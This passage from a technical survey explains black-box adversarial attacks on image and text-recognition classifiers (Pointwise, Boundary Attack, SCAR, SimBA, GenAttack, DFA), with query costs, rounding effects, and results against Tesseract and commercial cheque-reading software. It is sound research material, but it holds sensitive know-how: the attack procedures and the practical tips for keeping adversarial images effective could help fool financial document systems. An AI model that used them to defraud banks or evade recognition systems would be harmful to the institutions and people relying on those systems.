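Part of the explanation is that nearly all pixels in MNIST are close to black or white. If a pixel has a value of 0.1 and an attacker raises it by 0.3, it reaches 0.4, and rounding turns it back to black. Rounding alone can therefore block most changes of up to 0.3. The binarised network kept at least 74% accuracy under all the L-infinity attacks tested, without any adversarial training. Schott and colleagues conclude that a high score at this limit is weak evidence that a network has learned what digits look like.

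A complete flip changes a pixel by 1, more than three times the limit that Madry and colleagues used in training, so their network was never trained to withstand such changes. This explains why its L0 robustness did not improve, but not why it was worse than the plain network's.

### How many queries a run takes

Schott and colleagues report distances but no query counts. The cost of the resetting stage follows from the algorithm, however. A pass takes one query for every pixel that is still changed. If the noise changed $k$ pixels and $r$ remain at the end, the cheapest case is that the first pass makes all the resets and a second pass confirms that no more are possible:

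$$\text{queries} = k + r$$

In the worst case, each pass resets only one pixel:

$$\text{queries} = k + (k-1) + \dots + r = \frac{k(k+1) - r(r-1)}{2}$$

The first version's medians for the plain network, $k = 45$ and $r = 11$, give between 56 and 980 queries. By comparison, measuring the effect of every pixel once takes 785 queries on an image of this size and requires scores. The number of queries rises with the amount of noise. On a 299-by-299 colour photograph with noise on 5% of the values, the first pass alone would take about 13,400 queries.

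The noise stage can take longer than the resets. Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, documentation for an older version of the Python attack library, lists defaults of 100 noise levels and 10 repetitions, which allow up to 1,000 queries. Huawei (2019) stops after 100 iterations by default. Running the attack ten times per image makes both stages ten times as long.

For a targeted attack, Foolbox lets the user replace the noise with an image that already has the target label. Such an image may differ from the original in hundreds of pixels, so each pass would take hundreds of queries.

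Implementations also differ in how they organise the passes. Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.pointwise_attack* (2019) starts again in a new random order after every successful reset, and stops when one round has failed on all the remaining pixels. In the worked example, this takes four queries instead of seven, because the three failures after the first reset already complete a round. With more noise, it can take more queries than full passes, because the attack repeatedly retests pixels that it cannot reset. If the same 11 of 45 pixels fail every time, the attack averages about 80 queries with restarts, compared with 56 for full passes. Huawei's counter also leaves out three calls to the classifier per image, whose results go only into the log.

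### The binary search for each pixel

After the resets, the software versions try to make each remaining change smaller. Suppose a pixel was originally 0.2 and the noise set it to 1. The attack tries the midpoint, 0.6. If the label is still wrong, it tries 0.4, halfway between 0.6 and the original. If the correct label returns, it tries 0.5, and so on. Ten halvings locate the smallest sufficient change to within 0.001. This reduces the L2 distance without changing the L0 distance.

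On black-and-white images, this stage can't achieve anything because each pixel has only two possible values, with none in between to try. The attack has already found that restoring the original value brings back the correct label.

The search can still appear to work if a classifier accepts grey values and rounds them itself. If the noise turned a pixel from black to white, the search can lower it from 1 to just above 0.5 without affecting the label. This nearly halves the measured change, but the classifier still rounds the pixel to white and classifies the same black-and-white image.

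Meanwhile, the search uses up queries. In Huawei's code, a full round without any improvement takes 11 queries per pixel, one to try the reset again and ten for the search. For 11 remaining pixels, that is 121 queries, about twice the 56 that the resetting stage needs at best. In the current version of Foolbox, the `l2_binary_search` setting is on by default and is worth turning off for attacks on black-and-white images. Balkanski and colleagues used Foolbox's implementation for their tests on such images.

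### The Boundary Attack

The Pointwise attack follows the same general plan as the Boundary Attack, which *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2018) had introduced shortly before. Both start from a heavily altered image that the classifier already mislabels and move it back towards the original. The Boundary Attack, however, reduces the L2 distance and moves all the pixels together.

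It starts from an image of random pixel values or, for a targeted attack, from an image of the target class. In each iteration, the attack first takes a random step that keeps the distance to the original image the same, then checks that the label is still wrong. If it is, the attack takes a small step towards the original and checks again. It discards any step that brings back the correct label.

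The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. Close to the classifier's boundary, an input moved a short step sideways should still be misclassified about half the time, because the boundary is almost flat at that scale. If far fewer steps succeed, the attack shortens them. It stops when the steps towards the original input are close to zero.

On MNIST, the Boundary Attack reached a median L2 distance of about 1.7, compared with about 1.3 for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. The Pointwise attack typically flips nine pixels completely on the plain network, which gives a larger L2 distance of 3, but the Boundary Attack can spread faint changes over most of the image.

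Reaching such small distances takes many queries. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million queries before it converged. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 evaluations of the network and as many gradient computations. But an attacker can stop the Boundary Attack much earlier. In one targeted example, people could see no trace of the starting image, a dalmatian, after about 10,000 queries.

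Brendel and colleagues also showed that defensive distillation, which makes probabilities too extreme for many score-based attacks, gives little protection when the attacker reads only labels. On MNIST, distillation raised the median squared L2 distance per pixel only from 0.0036 to 0.0042. On CIFAR-10, the distance more than doubled, but only to 0.000013.

They then used only the top label to attack two commercial image services from Clarifai, one for brand logos and one for celebrities. These were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. Most of the altered images had squared distances per pixel between 0.001 and 0.01, and some showed slight visible noise.

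Label-only attacks have their own weakness because they rely on every label the classifier returns. *PopSkipJump* (2021) tested the Boundary Attack on classifiers that return a random wrong label 5% of the time. These errors broke the attack even when it queried each image three times and took the majority label. The Pointwise attack should have the same problem, since a single random wrong label can make it keep a reset that restores the correct class. If resetting any of 11 pixels restores the correct class in each of two passes, the attack makes 22 queries that should return the correct label. At a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one error among them is about 68%.

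Binarisation hinders the Boundary Attack much more than the Pointwise attack. In the first version of Schott and colleagues' results, it raised the Pointwise attack's median only from 11 to 15 pixels. The Boundary Attack's median distance, divided by the number of pixels, rose from 0.001 to 0.085, which was worse than the 0.055 that simple Gaussian noise achieved. Much closer adversarial images existed, since a white-box attack found them at a median distance of 0.011. The likely cause is that most small steps no longer change any pixel after rounding, so the labels give the Boundary Attack almost no guidance, whereas the Pointwise attack tests complete flips, which rounding leaves intact.

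## Black-and-white images: SCAR, Pointwise and SimBA on the same models

Schott and colleagues tested rounding images to black and white as a defence. Software that reads text from cheques, receipts, passports and number plates often does this as its first processing step. Balkanski and colleagues designed an attack for such systems, SCAR (Shaded Combinatorial Attack on Recognition systems), and compared it with the Pointwise attack and a third method, SimBA, on the same classifiers. SCAR and SimBA use class scores, while Pointwise uses only labels.

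### Why small steps fail

Rounding erases small changes, as the tests on the binarised network showed. An attack limited to changing each pixel by at most 0.3, as GenAttack was on MNIST, could never turn a black pixel white. Derivatives estimated from small pixel changes would always be zero.

However, rounding doesn't make a classifier label images as people do. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a rounding model that resists L-infinity changes below about 0.5. The paper also shows pairs of digits that people read differently but that become identical after rounding, so the model must give both the same label.

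An attacker with the weights can get around this problem. In *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Networks for Event-based Vision*, Büchel, Hu and colleagues (2021) kept a copy of the image that could hold grey values. They computed each gradient on the image rounded to black and white but added the step to the grey copy, where small steps could build up until a pixel flipped. An attacker without the weights has no gradients to add up and has to test complete flips.

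### Greedy flipping

The simplest such attack is the greedy search described in the first section. In each round it flips the pixel with the largest gain, which is the fall in the true class's score:

$$g_p = F(x')_y - F(x' \oplus e_p)_y$$

Here $x'$ is the current image and $x' \oplus e_p$ is the same image with pixel $p$ flipped. The gain is the negative of the measured derivative used earlier to run JSMA without the weights, for one class. The attack stops when the label changes or the number of flips reaches the limit.

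Seven flips on a 784-pixel image take $7 \times 784 = 5{,}488$ queries, and the number of queries per flip grows with the number of pixels. Balkanski and colleagues also attacked images of handwritten numbers that had about 50,000 pixels each, where a single greedy flip would take about 50,000 queries.

The greedy attack also often places a single black pixel in the middle of a white area, where it is easy to see. The L0 distance does not measure this drawback.

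### What SCAR changes

SCAR only considers flipping pixels at the edges between black and white. A pixel is on an edge if at least one of its eight neighbours has the opposite colour. Flips there look like a slightly uneven pen stroke. The restriction also leaves fewer pixels to test, although the attack may need a few more flips.

SCAR then saves queries by guessing where the next good pixel will be. Each round works like this:

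1. Query the eight neighbours of the last flipped pixel, and every pixel whose latest measured gain was at least 0.1.
2. If any of these still has a gain of at least 0.1, flip the best one and start the next round.
3. Otherwise, query every edge pixel and flip the one with the largest gain, even if that gain is below 0.1.

Suppose an image has 150 edge pixels. The first round has no earlier results to use, so it takes 150 queries. If a later round has three remembered pixels and one of the candidates passes the threshold, it takes at most 11 queries.

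The threshold limits how often this can happen. The score is a probability, so if every flip lowers it, it can fall by 0.1 at most ten times. Against a very confident classifier, the first few flips may lower the score only from 0.999 to 0.95, and each of them requires a full scan of the edges. The shortcuts help most once the classifier's confidence has started to fall.

For a targeted attack, SCAR measures how much each flip raises the target's score instead.

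Balkanski and colleagues plot SCAR's query counts on digits but do not list them. Büchel and colleagues implemented the attack from its published description and ran it on 1,000 black-and-white MNIST digits, using a network that closely resembled one from the original study. They compared SCAR with three white-box attacks. PGD (projected gradient descent) repeatedly follows the gradient, here with the grey copy described above. Probabilistic PGD adjusts each pixel's probability of being on, and SparseFool tries to change few pixels.

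| Attack | Access | Success rate | Median queries | Median flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAR | scores | 100% | 1,175 | 7 |
| SparseFool | weights | 99.9% | 11 | 14 |
| Probabilistic PGD | weights | 99.7% | 275 | 23 |
| PGD | weights | 98.9% | 102 | 50 |

SCAR's median query count works out to roughly 170 per flip, and the total is about a fifth of the 5,488 queries that seven greedy flips would take. It also changed half as many pixels as the best white-box attack, probably because SCAR measures the actual effect of each flip, while a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change. The white-box attacks needed far fewer queries because one gradient covers every pixel at once.

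SCAR's total query count grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels times the number of flips, because a round never takes more than two queries per pixel. Büchel and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that the count grows exponentially with the size of the input. Even so, SCAR needs too many queries for the video-like recordings they wanted to attack, which have over 100,000 on-off values each.

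### SimBA: keep any flip that helps

SimBA, short for Simple Black-box Attack, uses no queries to search for the best pixel. The original version, described in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), picks a random colour value that it has not tried and raises it by a fixed step. If the true class's score falls, it keeps the change. Otherwise, it tries lowering the value, and if that fails too, it leaves the value unchanged. Each update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

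SimBA works well on photographs. With a step of 0.2, it fooled an ImageNet network on 98.6% of 1,000 images, using a median of 944 queries. It also removed the top three Google Cloud Vision labels from about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries each.

SimBA needs so few queries because it can make many small changes. After $T$ updates of size $\epsilon$ to different values, the L2 distance is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$. The average distance on ImageNet was 3.98, which at $\epsilon = 0.2$ corresponds to about 400 changed values. These changes are hard to see on a large photograph, but on a black-and-white digit each change flips a pixel completely, and 400 flips would invert half the image.

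(Guo and colleagues also made a version that adds low-frequency wave patterns instead of changing single values. It needed fewer queries on ImageNet, but it alters every pixel slightly, so it doesn't suit black-and-white images.)

For the black-and-white version of SimBA, Balkanski and colleagues set the step to 1. Each pixel then has only one possible change, from black to white or white to black, so testing it takes one query. SimBA keeps any flip that lowers the score, whether by 0.0001 or by 0.3. If half of all flips help a little and the limit is 20 flips, the attack reaches the limit after about 40 queries, and most of the flips it has kept barely lower the score.

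### Results on digits and letters

Balkanski and colleagues compared the attacks on MNIST and EMNIST, a similar dataset that includes handwritten letters. They converted every pixel to black or white, with the cutoff at the midpoint of its range. They kept only lowercase letters, because mistaking a capital for its lowercase form would not change a word's meaning. For each dataset they trained logistic regression, a support vector machine, a two-layer network, a convolutional network and LeNet. Accuracy ranged from 91.9% to 99.0% on digits and from 80.9% to 95.0% on letters. They then ran the attacks on ten correctly classified images per class, for a total of 100 digits and 260 letters.

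The limit on flips depended on the amount of writing in the image:

$$k = \frac{1}{5} \cdot \frac{\text{number of foreground pixels}}{\text{number of characters}}$$

The limit is 20 flips for a digit drawn with 100 pixels but only 10 for a whole four-letter word drawn with 200, so it is stricter for longer text.

The table gives approximate success rates within this limit for one network per dataset, which Balkanski and colleagues present as typical of the neural networks.

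| Attack | Access | MNIST, convolutional network | EMNIST, LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy flipping | scores | near 100% | near 100% |
| SCAR | scores | near 100% | near 100% |
| Pointwise | labels | 85% | 98% |
| SimBA | scores | 40% | 65% |

Greedy flipping fooled the MNIST network on 80% of the digits with at most seven flips, or 0.9% of the pixels. SCAR needed slightly more flips but far fewer queries, and its changes were harder to see. SimBA reached its final success rate after very few queries, and more queries would not have helped because it had used up its flips.

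Pointwise changed more pixels than SCAR on average and fewer than SimBA. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, so it probably failed on some MNIST images because it could not reduce the number of changed pixels below the limit. Running it ten times and keeping the best result, as Schott and colleagues did, might have succeeded on some of these images, but would have taken about ten times as many queries.

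SCAR's lead over Pointwise therefore comes from both a better search and more information. An attacker who sees only labels can't run SCAR. Access to scores doesn't guarantee a better attack, since SimBA had the same access as SCAR and did worse than Pointwise, which uses only labels.

Some successful attacks may also have changed what people see in the image. Büchel and colleagues give the example of a 7 that looked like a 9 to both people and the network after SparseFool closed its upper left side.

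### Handwritten numbers and printed words

The next target was a network that reads complete numbers of two to eight digits from real cheques of a Uruguayan bank. Balkanski and colleagues trained it themselves, and its 85.7% precision would have won a 2014 competition on the same data. SimBA succeeded on fewer than 20% of the images because it scattered its flips over all the digits, so no single digit changed enough to be misread. Pointwise succeeded often and used few queries, but SCAR and greedy flipping changed fewer pixels.

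To test whether printed text is safer because its letters always have the same shape, the team attacked Tesseract, a popular open-source text reader that Google sponsors. They printed four-letter words in Arial and chose 100 at random from those that Tesseract read correctly. An attack counted as successful only if Tesseract returned a different word that was in the English dictionary, so getting it to read "one" as "oe" was a failure.

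SCAR changed 76 of the 100 words in the paper's full list, and flipping one pixel was enough for about half of the words. It turned "race" into "rate", "full" into "fall" and "deep" into "sleep", but did not change others, such as "news" and "game". Some changes, such as "tell" to "tel", would be of little use to an attacker.

Balkanski and colleagues suggest that SCAR did worse here than on digits because most combinations of letters are not words. Any wrong digit is a valid answer, but an attack may have to change several letters in a word to turn it into another word.

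Pointwise had the highest success rate on Tesseract. The paper doesn't explain why, but the direction of the search may matter. SCAR lowers the score of the correct word without targeting another word, so it can end at a string that isn't in the dictionary. If Pointwise starts from a noisy image that Tesseract already reads as another valid word, it only has to keep that reading while removing noise.

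The results on Tesseract also show why random flips work poorly on text. When SCAR attacked the word "idle", most single flips raised the correct word's score. A black-and-white pixel can only move one way, but a value in a photograph can move up or down, and Guo and colleagues found that one of these directions lowered the true class's score for 73% of randomly chosen values.

### Cheque-reading software

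Balkanski and colleagues also licensed commercial software from companies that supply major US banks. The software uses one model to read the amount on a cheque from the digits and another to read it from the words, and flags the cheque if the two amounts differ. A successful attack must therefore make both models return the same wrong amount. The models also output scores for only a few of their most probable amounts, so the attacker often has no score for a particular wrong amount.

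The attack succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques, or 17.1%. In most of these cases, both models assigned at least 50% confidence to the wrong amount. The paper reports this share as 76.5%, which is not a whole number of cheques out of 19. The averages below cover only these high-confidence cases.

| Model | Average queries | Average flips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in digits | 1,615 | 11.77 |
| Amount in words | 8,757 | 14.85 |

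The cheque images were about 1,000 pixels wide, so these changes were tiny. Successful attacks took about 10,400 queries per cheque in total across the two models. The paper presents the result as a serious weakness, which it is for a system that handles money. But the attack failed on 83% of the cheques, compared with almost none of the single digits, which suggests that checking one reading against another gives considerable protection.

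### Classifiers that resist many flips

The limits on attacks mentioned in the first section come from two theorems that Balkanski and colleagues proved. The first theorem concerns a linear classifier with $m$ classes. It is easiest to follow with pixel values of −1 and 1. Each class $i$ has a template image $w_i$, and its score for an image $x$ is

$$x \cdot w_i = d - 2\,D(x, w_i)$$

where $D$ is the number of pixels in which the two differ. An image identical to its own class's template scores $d$, the maximum.

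Two random black-and-white templates differ in about half of their pixels. The proof shows that, for some choice of $m$ templates, every pair differs in more than $d/2 - \sqrt{2d \ln m}$ pixels. On the template of class $i$, every other class then scores less than $2\sqrt{2d \ln m}$. One flip lowers the leading score by 2 and raises a rival's by at most 2, so it narrows the gap by at most 4. The label therefore survives at least

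$$\frac{d - 2\sqrt{2d \ln m}}{4} = \frac{d}{4} - \frac{\sqrt{2d \ln m}}{2}$$

flips. For 784 pixels and ten classes, the gap is about 664, so no attack can change the label with 165 flips or fewer.

The second theorem is about random images instead of the most robust one in each class. Its classifier labels an image by whether more or fewer than half of its pixels are white, with one chosen pixel breaking ties. At least half of all random images are $\sqrt{d}/4$ or more flips from the halfway point, so the average distance is at least $\sqrt{d}/8$. For 784 pixels the bound is only 3.5 flips, but the true average is about 11, because the number of white pixels in a random image has a standard deviation of 14.

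These theorems are consistent with the experiments because they prove only that such classifiers exist, not that training produces them. The templates in the first proof look like random noise, and a classifier that counts white pixels can't recognize handwriting. A handwriting classifier has to distinguish a 1 from a 7, and some 1s and 7s differ in only a few pixels.

### Newer document readers

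Recent systems often read a whole page and return text, without giving a score for each possible answer. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, attacked DeepSeek-OCR, an open-weight model of this kind, using only the text it returned. They made their own score by comparing that text with the model's reading of the original page:

$$\rho = \frac{2M}{|a| + |b|}$$

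$M$ is the total length of the matching parts of the two texts, and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the texts. For "cat" and "cart", the matching parts are "ca" and "t", so $\rho = 6/7$, or about 0.86. Sun and colleagues consider text output less informative than a class label, but it can be more useful to an attacker because a page of text can get worse gradually, while a label changes all at once.

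The attack estimated derivatives of $\rho$ along random directions, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and at most 181 queries per page. Success meant lowering $\rho$ to 0.05 or less, which the attack did on none of the nine test pages. On a separate demonstration page, $\rho$ fell to 0.057 and the model repeated itself until its output had grown from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. Attempts to make the model write a chosen text failed.

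This is weak evidence that DeepSeek-OCR is robust, because the query budget was small compared with the thousands of queries SCAR used on cheques. The model also received each image as a JPEG with whole-number pixel values, which can erase the small changes that the estimates depend on.

The weights make a large difference here too. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) ran a white-box attack on two models that answer questions about documents. The attack made Pix2Struct give a chosen wrong answer on nearly 100% of invoices and Donut on just under 80%, although the limit for Donut was four times as large. When the attack had to control two answers on the same invoice, its success rate on Donut fell almost to zero. Having to fool two readers at once also made the cheque attack much harder.

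Much of the other recent work on text-recognition models also assumes access to the weights. For example, *TopoReformer* (2025) tests a defence against FAWA, a white-box attack that disguises its changes as a watermark. Like SCAR's edge flips, the watermark puts the changes where a human reader is unlikely to find them suspicious.

If the changes don't have to be hidden, the attacker may not need a search. Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, altered images of university assignments so that students could not easily copy the text into a chatbot. They changed the text spacing, faded some letters more than others and added stripes and noise, none of which requires queries. The character error rate is the number of single-character corrections needed to turn the extracted text into the true text, divided by the length of the true text.

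| Text reader | Error rate, original assignments | Error rate, altered assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 2.3% | 100% |
| EasyOCR | 6.9% | 55.9% |
| GOT-OCR2 | 30.7% | 48.1% |

GOT-OCR2, the newest design of the three, seems the most resistant, but there were only nine assignments. On a set of school reading passages, however, its error rate rose from 0.8% to 90.4%, while Tesseract's rose from 1.0% to 38.8%. Salaun and colleagues also tried three label-only attacks, treating the whole recognised text as the label. ADBA, which compares two directions of change without measuring the exact distance to the boundary along either, consistently damaged the readings more than RayS and SurFree did.

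## Whole-number pixels: what rounding does to GenAttack and its rivals

Every stored image limits the values its pixels can take, and black-and-white images are an extreme case. An ordinary image file stores each grey or colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change is one grey level. Classifiers scale these numbers to a small range, such as 0 to 1, before passing them to the network. Most attacks search that range directly, where a value can correspond to 100.4 grey levels, and round only when they save the result.

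### How rounding undoes an attack

Suppose the true class's logit is 10 higher than the target class's, and only three pixels affect this lead. Each added grey level cuts the lead by 2 in the first pixel, 3 in the second and 1 in the third.

| Image | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Lead of the true class | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 150 | 200 | 10 | correct |
| Result of the attack | 101.4 | 152.4 | 200.4 | −0.4 | wrong |
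| Rounded to the nearest whole number | 101 | 152 | 200 | 2 | correct |
| Rounded, then pixel 2 raised by one | 101 | 153 | 200 | −1 | wrong |

Rounding moves each pixel by only 0.4 of a grey level, but that is enough to restore the correct label because the attack had barely crossed the boundary between the classes. Attacks that stop at their first success, or that make the change as small as possible, often end this close to the boundary. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that rounding made almost no difference when the changes were large.

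The last row shows a fix that Carlini and Wagner used in 2016. If an image no longer fooled the classifier after rounding, they searched nearby whole-number images by changing one pixel at a time, and this search never failed. They also counted an attack as successful only if the rounded image fooled the classifier. Few others did the same, and users of attack software later complained on GitHub that their adversarial images stopped working once saved.

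### What the tools lost

In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) examined 35 published methods for finding adversarial examples or proving that none exist near a given image. They found that 34 search over real numbers and that 29 of those don't account for rounding.

They then ran 20 public tools with default settings. For $N$ test images, let $N_v$ be the number on which the attack succeeds before rounding and $N_i$ the number on which it still succeeds afterwards. The success rates are $N_v/N$ and $N_i/N$, and the loss is the share of apparent successes that disappear:

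$$\text{loss} = \frac{N_v - N_i}{N_v}$$

Fourteen of the 20 tools lost some successes, and eight lost more than half. The table shows some of the ImageNet results, with 100 images per tool. BIM, the basic iterative method, is a white-box attack that repeatedly follows the gradient in steps of whole grey levels. Bandits is a more query-efficient successor to the evolution-strategies attack by Ilyas and colleagues.

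| Tool | Access | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | weights | 100% | 100% |
| JSMA | weights | 96% | 96% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | weights | 100% | 10% |
| GenAttack | scores | 100% | 91% |
| Evolution strategies | scores | 100% | 53% |
| Bandits | scores | 94% | 11% |
| ZOO | scores | 58% | 6% |
| Boundary Attack | labels | 100% | 28% |

JSMA lost nothing because it only sets pixels to 0 or 255. Carlini and Wagner's attack lost the most successes because its changes were so small. Its mean squared change corresponds to about 0.3 of a grey level per value, and rounding to the nearest whole number erases any change below 0.5. (This ImageNet version of the attack lacks the one-pixel repair. On MNIST, the repair raised success after rounding from 23% to 99.7%.)

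It is unclear which way the tools rounded. The journal version of the study, by Bu, Zhao and colleagues, reports that the tools round down by default, which can move a value by almost a full grey level. But the 2019 version lists maximum errors of about 0.5, which fits rounding to the nearest whole number. If the tools did round down, a better rounding rule would reduce some of the losses.

### GenAttack's different losses

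GenAttack fared better than the other query-based attacks in the table. Its large changes probably helped. The default limit of 0.05 equals 12.75 grey levels, and even at the minimum mutation range, one mutation can change a value by up to 1.9 grey levels. But their size can't be the only reason, because Bandits made slightly larger changes on average under the same limit and still fell from 94% to 11%.

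Bu and colleagues give several figures for GenAttack, all for the ImageNet network Inception-v3.

| Setting | Limit in grey levels | Success before rounding | Success after rounding | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 10 | 100% | 93% | 4,008 |
| Targeted, 11th most likely class | 10 | 100% | 84% | 12,369 |
| Targeted, default settings | 12.75 | 100% | 91% | 24,728 |
| Targeted, lower limit | 10 | 97% | 56% | 33,273 |
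| Targeted, lower limit, no adaptive mutation | 10 | 99% | 46% | 45,576 |

The falls from 100% to 93% and from 100% to 84% therefore come from the same network and limit, but the first is for untargeted attacks and the second for targeted ones. The 84% and 56% rows also share a limit, and the choice of target probably explains much of the gap between them, since GenAttack's code picks a random class by default, which is usually harder to reach than the 11th most likely of 1,000. The mutation settings may have differed too. For random targets, which Alzantot and colleagues used in their experiments, 84% is probably too high an estimate at a limit of 10 grey levels.

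There is no such figure for MNIST because Bu and colleagues leave out GenAttack's MNIST version, which they call "buggy" in a note to their results without describing the fault. The original MNIST result, 100% success with a median of 996 queries, may still be correct, since the original experiments may have used different code from the public release. Until someone finds and fixes the fault, a failed rerun wouldn't disprove that result.

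The published MNIST command differs from the paper in population size and mutation probability, and it also sets the mutation range to 0.5 instead of 1. It stops after 10,000 generations, which is about 30,000 queries with a population of four, compared with the paper's limit of 100,000.

### Rounding before the query

An online service usually accepts image files, so attackers have to round every image they send, not just the last one. ZOO could not work this way as published, because rounding would erase its steps of about 0.03 of a grey level.

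GenAttack could round each child before querying it and otherwise run as before. Rounding would erase some small mutations, but any successful image would have whole-number pixels. The public code from Alzantot and colleagues instead passes unrounded values between −0.5 and 0.5 straight to the network and stops when one of these images gets the target label. Bu and colleagues classify GenAttack, ZOO and AutoZOOM as "gray-box" because an attacker who supplies such values has to know how the classifier converts pixel values. Some networks use a range from −1 to 1, and others subtract the average pixel value of the training images. An attacker who sends ordinary image files doesn't need to know which conversion the classifier uses.

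Bu and colleagues avoided rewriting the tools, so they didn't test GenAttack with rounded queries. They tried three other remedies:

- **A larger margin.** When Carlini and Wagner's attack had to continue until the target class was further ahead, success after rounding rose from 10% to 99%, and the typical change doubled to about 0.6 of a grey level. The same remedy made ZOO fail on every image.
- **Whole-number steps.** With steps of exactly one grey level, the evolution-strategies attack succeeded on 73% of images after rounding instead of 47%. But the average number of queries rose from 16,168 to 214,552.
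- **Guided rounding.** Rounding each value up or down according to the sign of its derivative raised Carlini and Wagner's attack from 10% to 82%. *DMS* (2024) develops this idea further by also moving the most influential pixels up or down by one.

Guided rounding takes little computation when the attacker has the classifier's weights. Without them, measuring one full set of derivatives for an ImageNet photograph takes far more queries than GenAttack needs for the whole attack.

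Attack libraries can introduce the problem even where the original method avoids it. When Bu and colleagues tested Foolbox, which has its own version of GenAttack, it ran a binary search after BIM by default. The search moves the image back towards the original until it is only just misclassified, and it raised BIM's loss from 0% to 90%. Foolbox was therefore counting successes that did not survive rounding. The Pointwise attack's final binary search can cause the same problem on greyscale images, although the attack's resetting stage leaves only whole numbers.

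Users of any library can check whether an adversarial image survives rounding by saving it in a lossless format such as PNG, loading it again and querying the classifier once more. Choosing a limit that is a whole number of grey levels also helps. The common MNIST limit of 0.3 is 76.5 grey levels, and lowering it to 76 removed the small rounding loss of the fast gradient sign method. Square Attack changes values by the full limit, so a whole-number limit should leave nothing to round.

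### DFA: searching whole numbers directly

Bu and colleagues also built a score-based attack that only ever tests whole-number images. They named it DFA, for Derivative-Free Attack. It keeps a small set of candidate changes and uses the bad ones as well as the good ones to decide where to look next:

1. Draw five random changes, with every value a whole number within the L-infinity limit. Add each to the original image and query the result.
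2. Rank the candidates. In a targeted attack, a higher target probability is better. In an untargeted attack, a higher probability for the second most likely class is better.
3. Label the best two candidates good and the other three bad.
4. Copy one of the good candidates and pick a few of its values at random. For each of these, narrow the allowed range to exclude values typical of the bad candidates, then draw a new whole number from what is left.
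5. Repeat step 4 until there are three new candidates, query them, and keep the best five of the old and new candidates together.
6. Return to step 3 unless the best candidate already fools the classifier.

Suppose the limit is 10 and the good candidate changes a pixel by 2, while the bad ones change it by 7, 9 and −4. Most of the bad values are higher than 2, so DFA lowers the upper end of the range to a random number between 2 and 7. If that number is 5, DFA picks the new change from the range −10 to 5. Three bad candidates are weak evidence about any one pixel, but using them requires no extra queries.

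The first five candidates take five queries, and each later round takes three. In one untargeted example, DFA needed 388 rounds, or 1,169 queries, to make Inception-v3 label a flamingo as a hook. On ImageNet, DFA searches a smaller noise image, here 100 by 100 pixels, and enlarges it, as GenAttack does.

The main comparison used 100 ImageNet images and a limit of 10 grey levels. Targeted attacks aimed for the 11th most likely class. Each success column gives the rate before and after rounding.

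| Attack | Untargeted success | Untargeted average queries | Targeted success | Targeted average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 89% → 5% | 85,368 | 69% → 5% | 203,683 |
| AutoZOOM | 100% → 57% | 2,224 | 95% → 43% | 14,322 |
| Evolution strategies | 100% → 77% | 4,741 | 100% → 47% | 13,421 |
| Bandits | 100% → 12% | 4,595 | not available | not available |
| GenAttack | 100% → 93% | 4,008 | 100% → 84% | 12,369 |
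| DFA | 99% → 99% | 4,746 | 96% → 96% | 12,740 |

On 200 MNIST digits, with a limit of 64 grey levels, DFA always succeeded, using an average of 817 queries for untargeted attacks and 1,593 for targeted ones. The measured-derivative attack by Bhagoji and colleagues succeeded on 94.5% of the digits when untargeted and 72% when targeted. It used 1,568 queries in both cases, enough to measure one full set of derivatives, and rounding did not weaken it.

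DFA also fooled the winning defence from a 2017 competition on all 100 ImageNet images, though with a limit of 32 grey levels. On a public MNIST challenge with an adversarially trained network, it succeeded on 10.5% of images, the same ones as the best white-box attack listed at the time.

### Is the comparison fair to DFA's rivals?

Bu and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the 20 tools with each other "may be unfair", and the same caution applies here. They ran the rivals with their published settings, which the rivals' designers had chosen for success on unrounded images. DFA checks for success on whole-number images and continues if an image fails, whereas GenAttack stops once an unrounded image succeeds, even if rounding would undo that success. The 16 images GenAttack lost in the targeted test are therefore weak evidence about genetic search as a method. Before rounding, GenAttack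 succeeded on more images than DFA in both tests.

The query counts have a similar flaw, because DFA's are for whole-number images and its rivals' are for unrounded ones. GenAttack's targeted attacks averaged 12,369 queries, but dividing the total by the 84 images that survived rounding gives about 14,700 per usable image. The same calculation gives about 13,300 for DFA, if its average includes the four failures. A version of GenAttack that rounded before each query might need more queries, but it would also recover some of the images lost to rounding.

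ZOO and AutoZOOM both limit L2 distance, so Bu and colleagues gave them an L2 limit of 20, equivalent to changing every value by 10 grey levels. That is generous, as DFA's untargeted images had an average L2 distance of 8.33. When the limit was 12, AutoZOOM's average rose from 2,224 queries to 4,971, slightly above DFA's average. But ZOO also tries to make the change as small as possible, and its typical change was only about one grey level, which partly explains its 5% success rate after rounding.

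DFA makes smaller changes than GenAttack, an advantage that doesn't depend on when each attack rounds. In the untargeted test, DFA's typical change was about 4 grey levels, compared with more than 6 for GenAttack. Both attacks had the same limit, and DFA used only 18% more queries.

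## Words and binary feature vectors: greedy, genetic and graph search

Whole-number pixel values are ordered, so grey level 101 looks almost the same as 100, but words have no such order. Replacing "terrible" with a random word usually spoils the sentence, so an attack on text needs a list of acceptable substitutes for each word. Aryal and colleagues note that a change to a malware file must not stop it from running or alter what it does.

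These rules narrow the search, but trying every altered text is still impossible for all but short texts. If each of $W$ words has $T$ substitutes, there are $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered texts. With four substitutes per word, a nine-word sentence has about two million altered texts, and a 100-word review has about $8 \times 10^{69}$.

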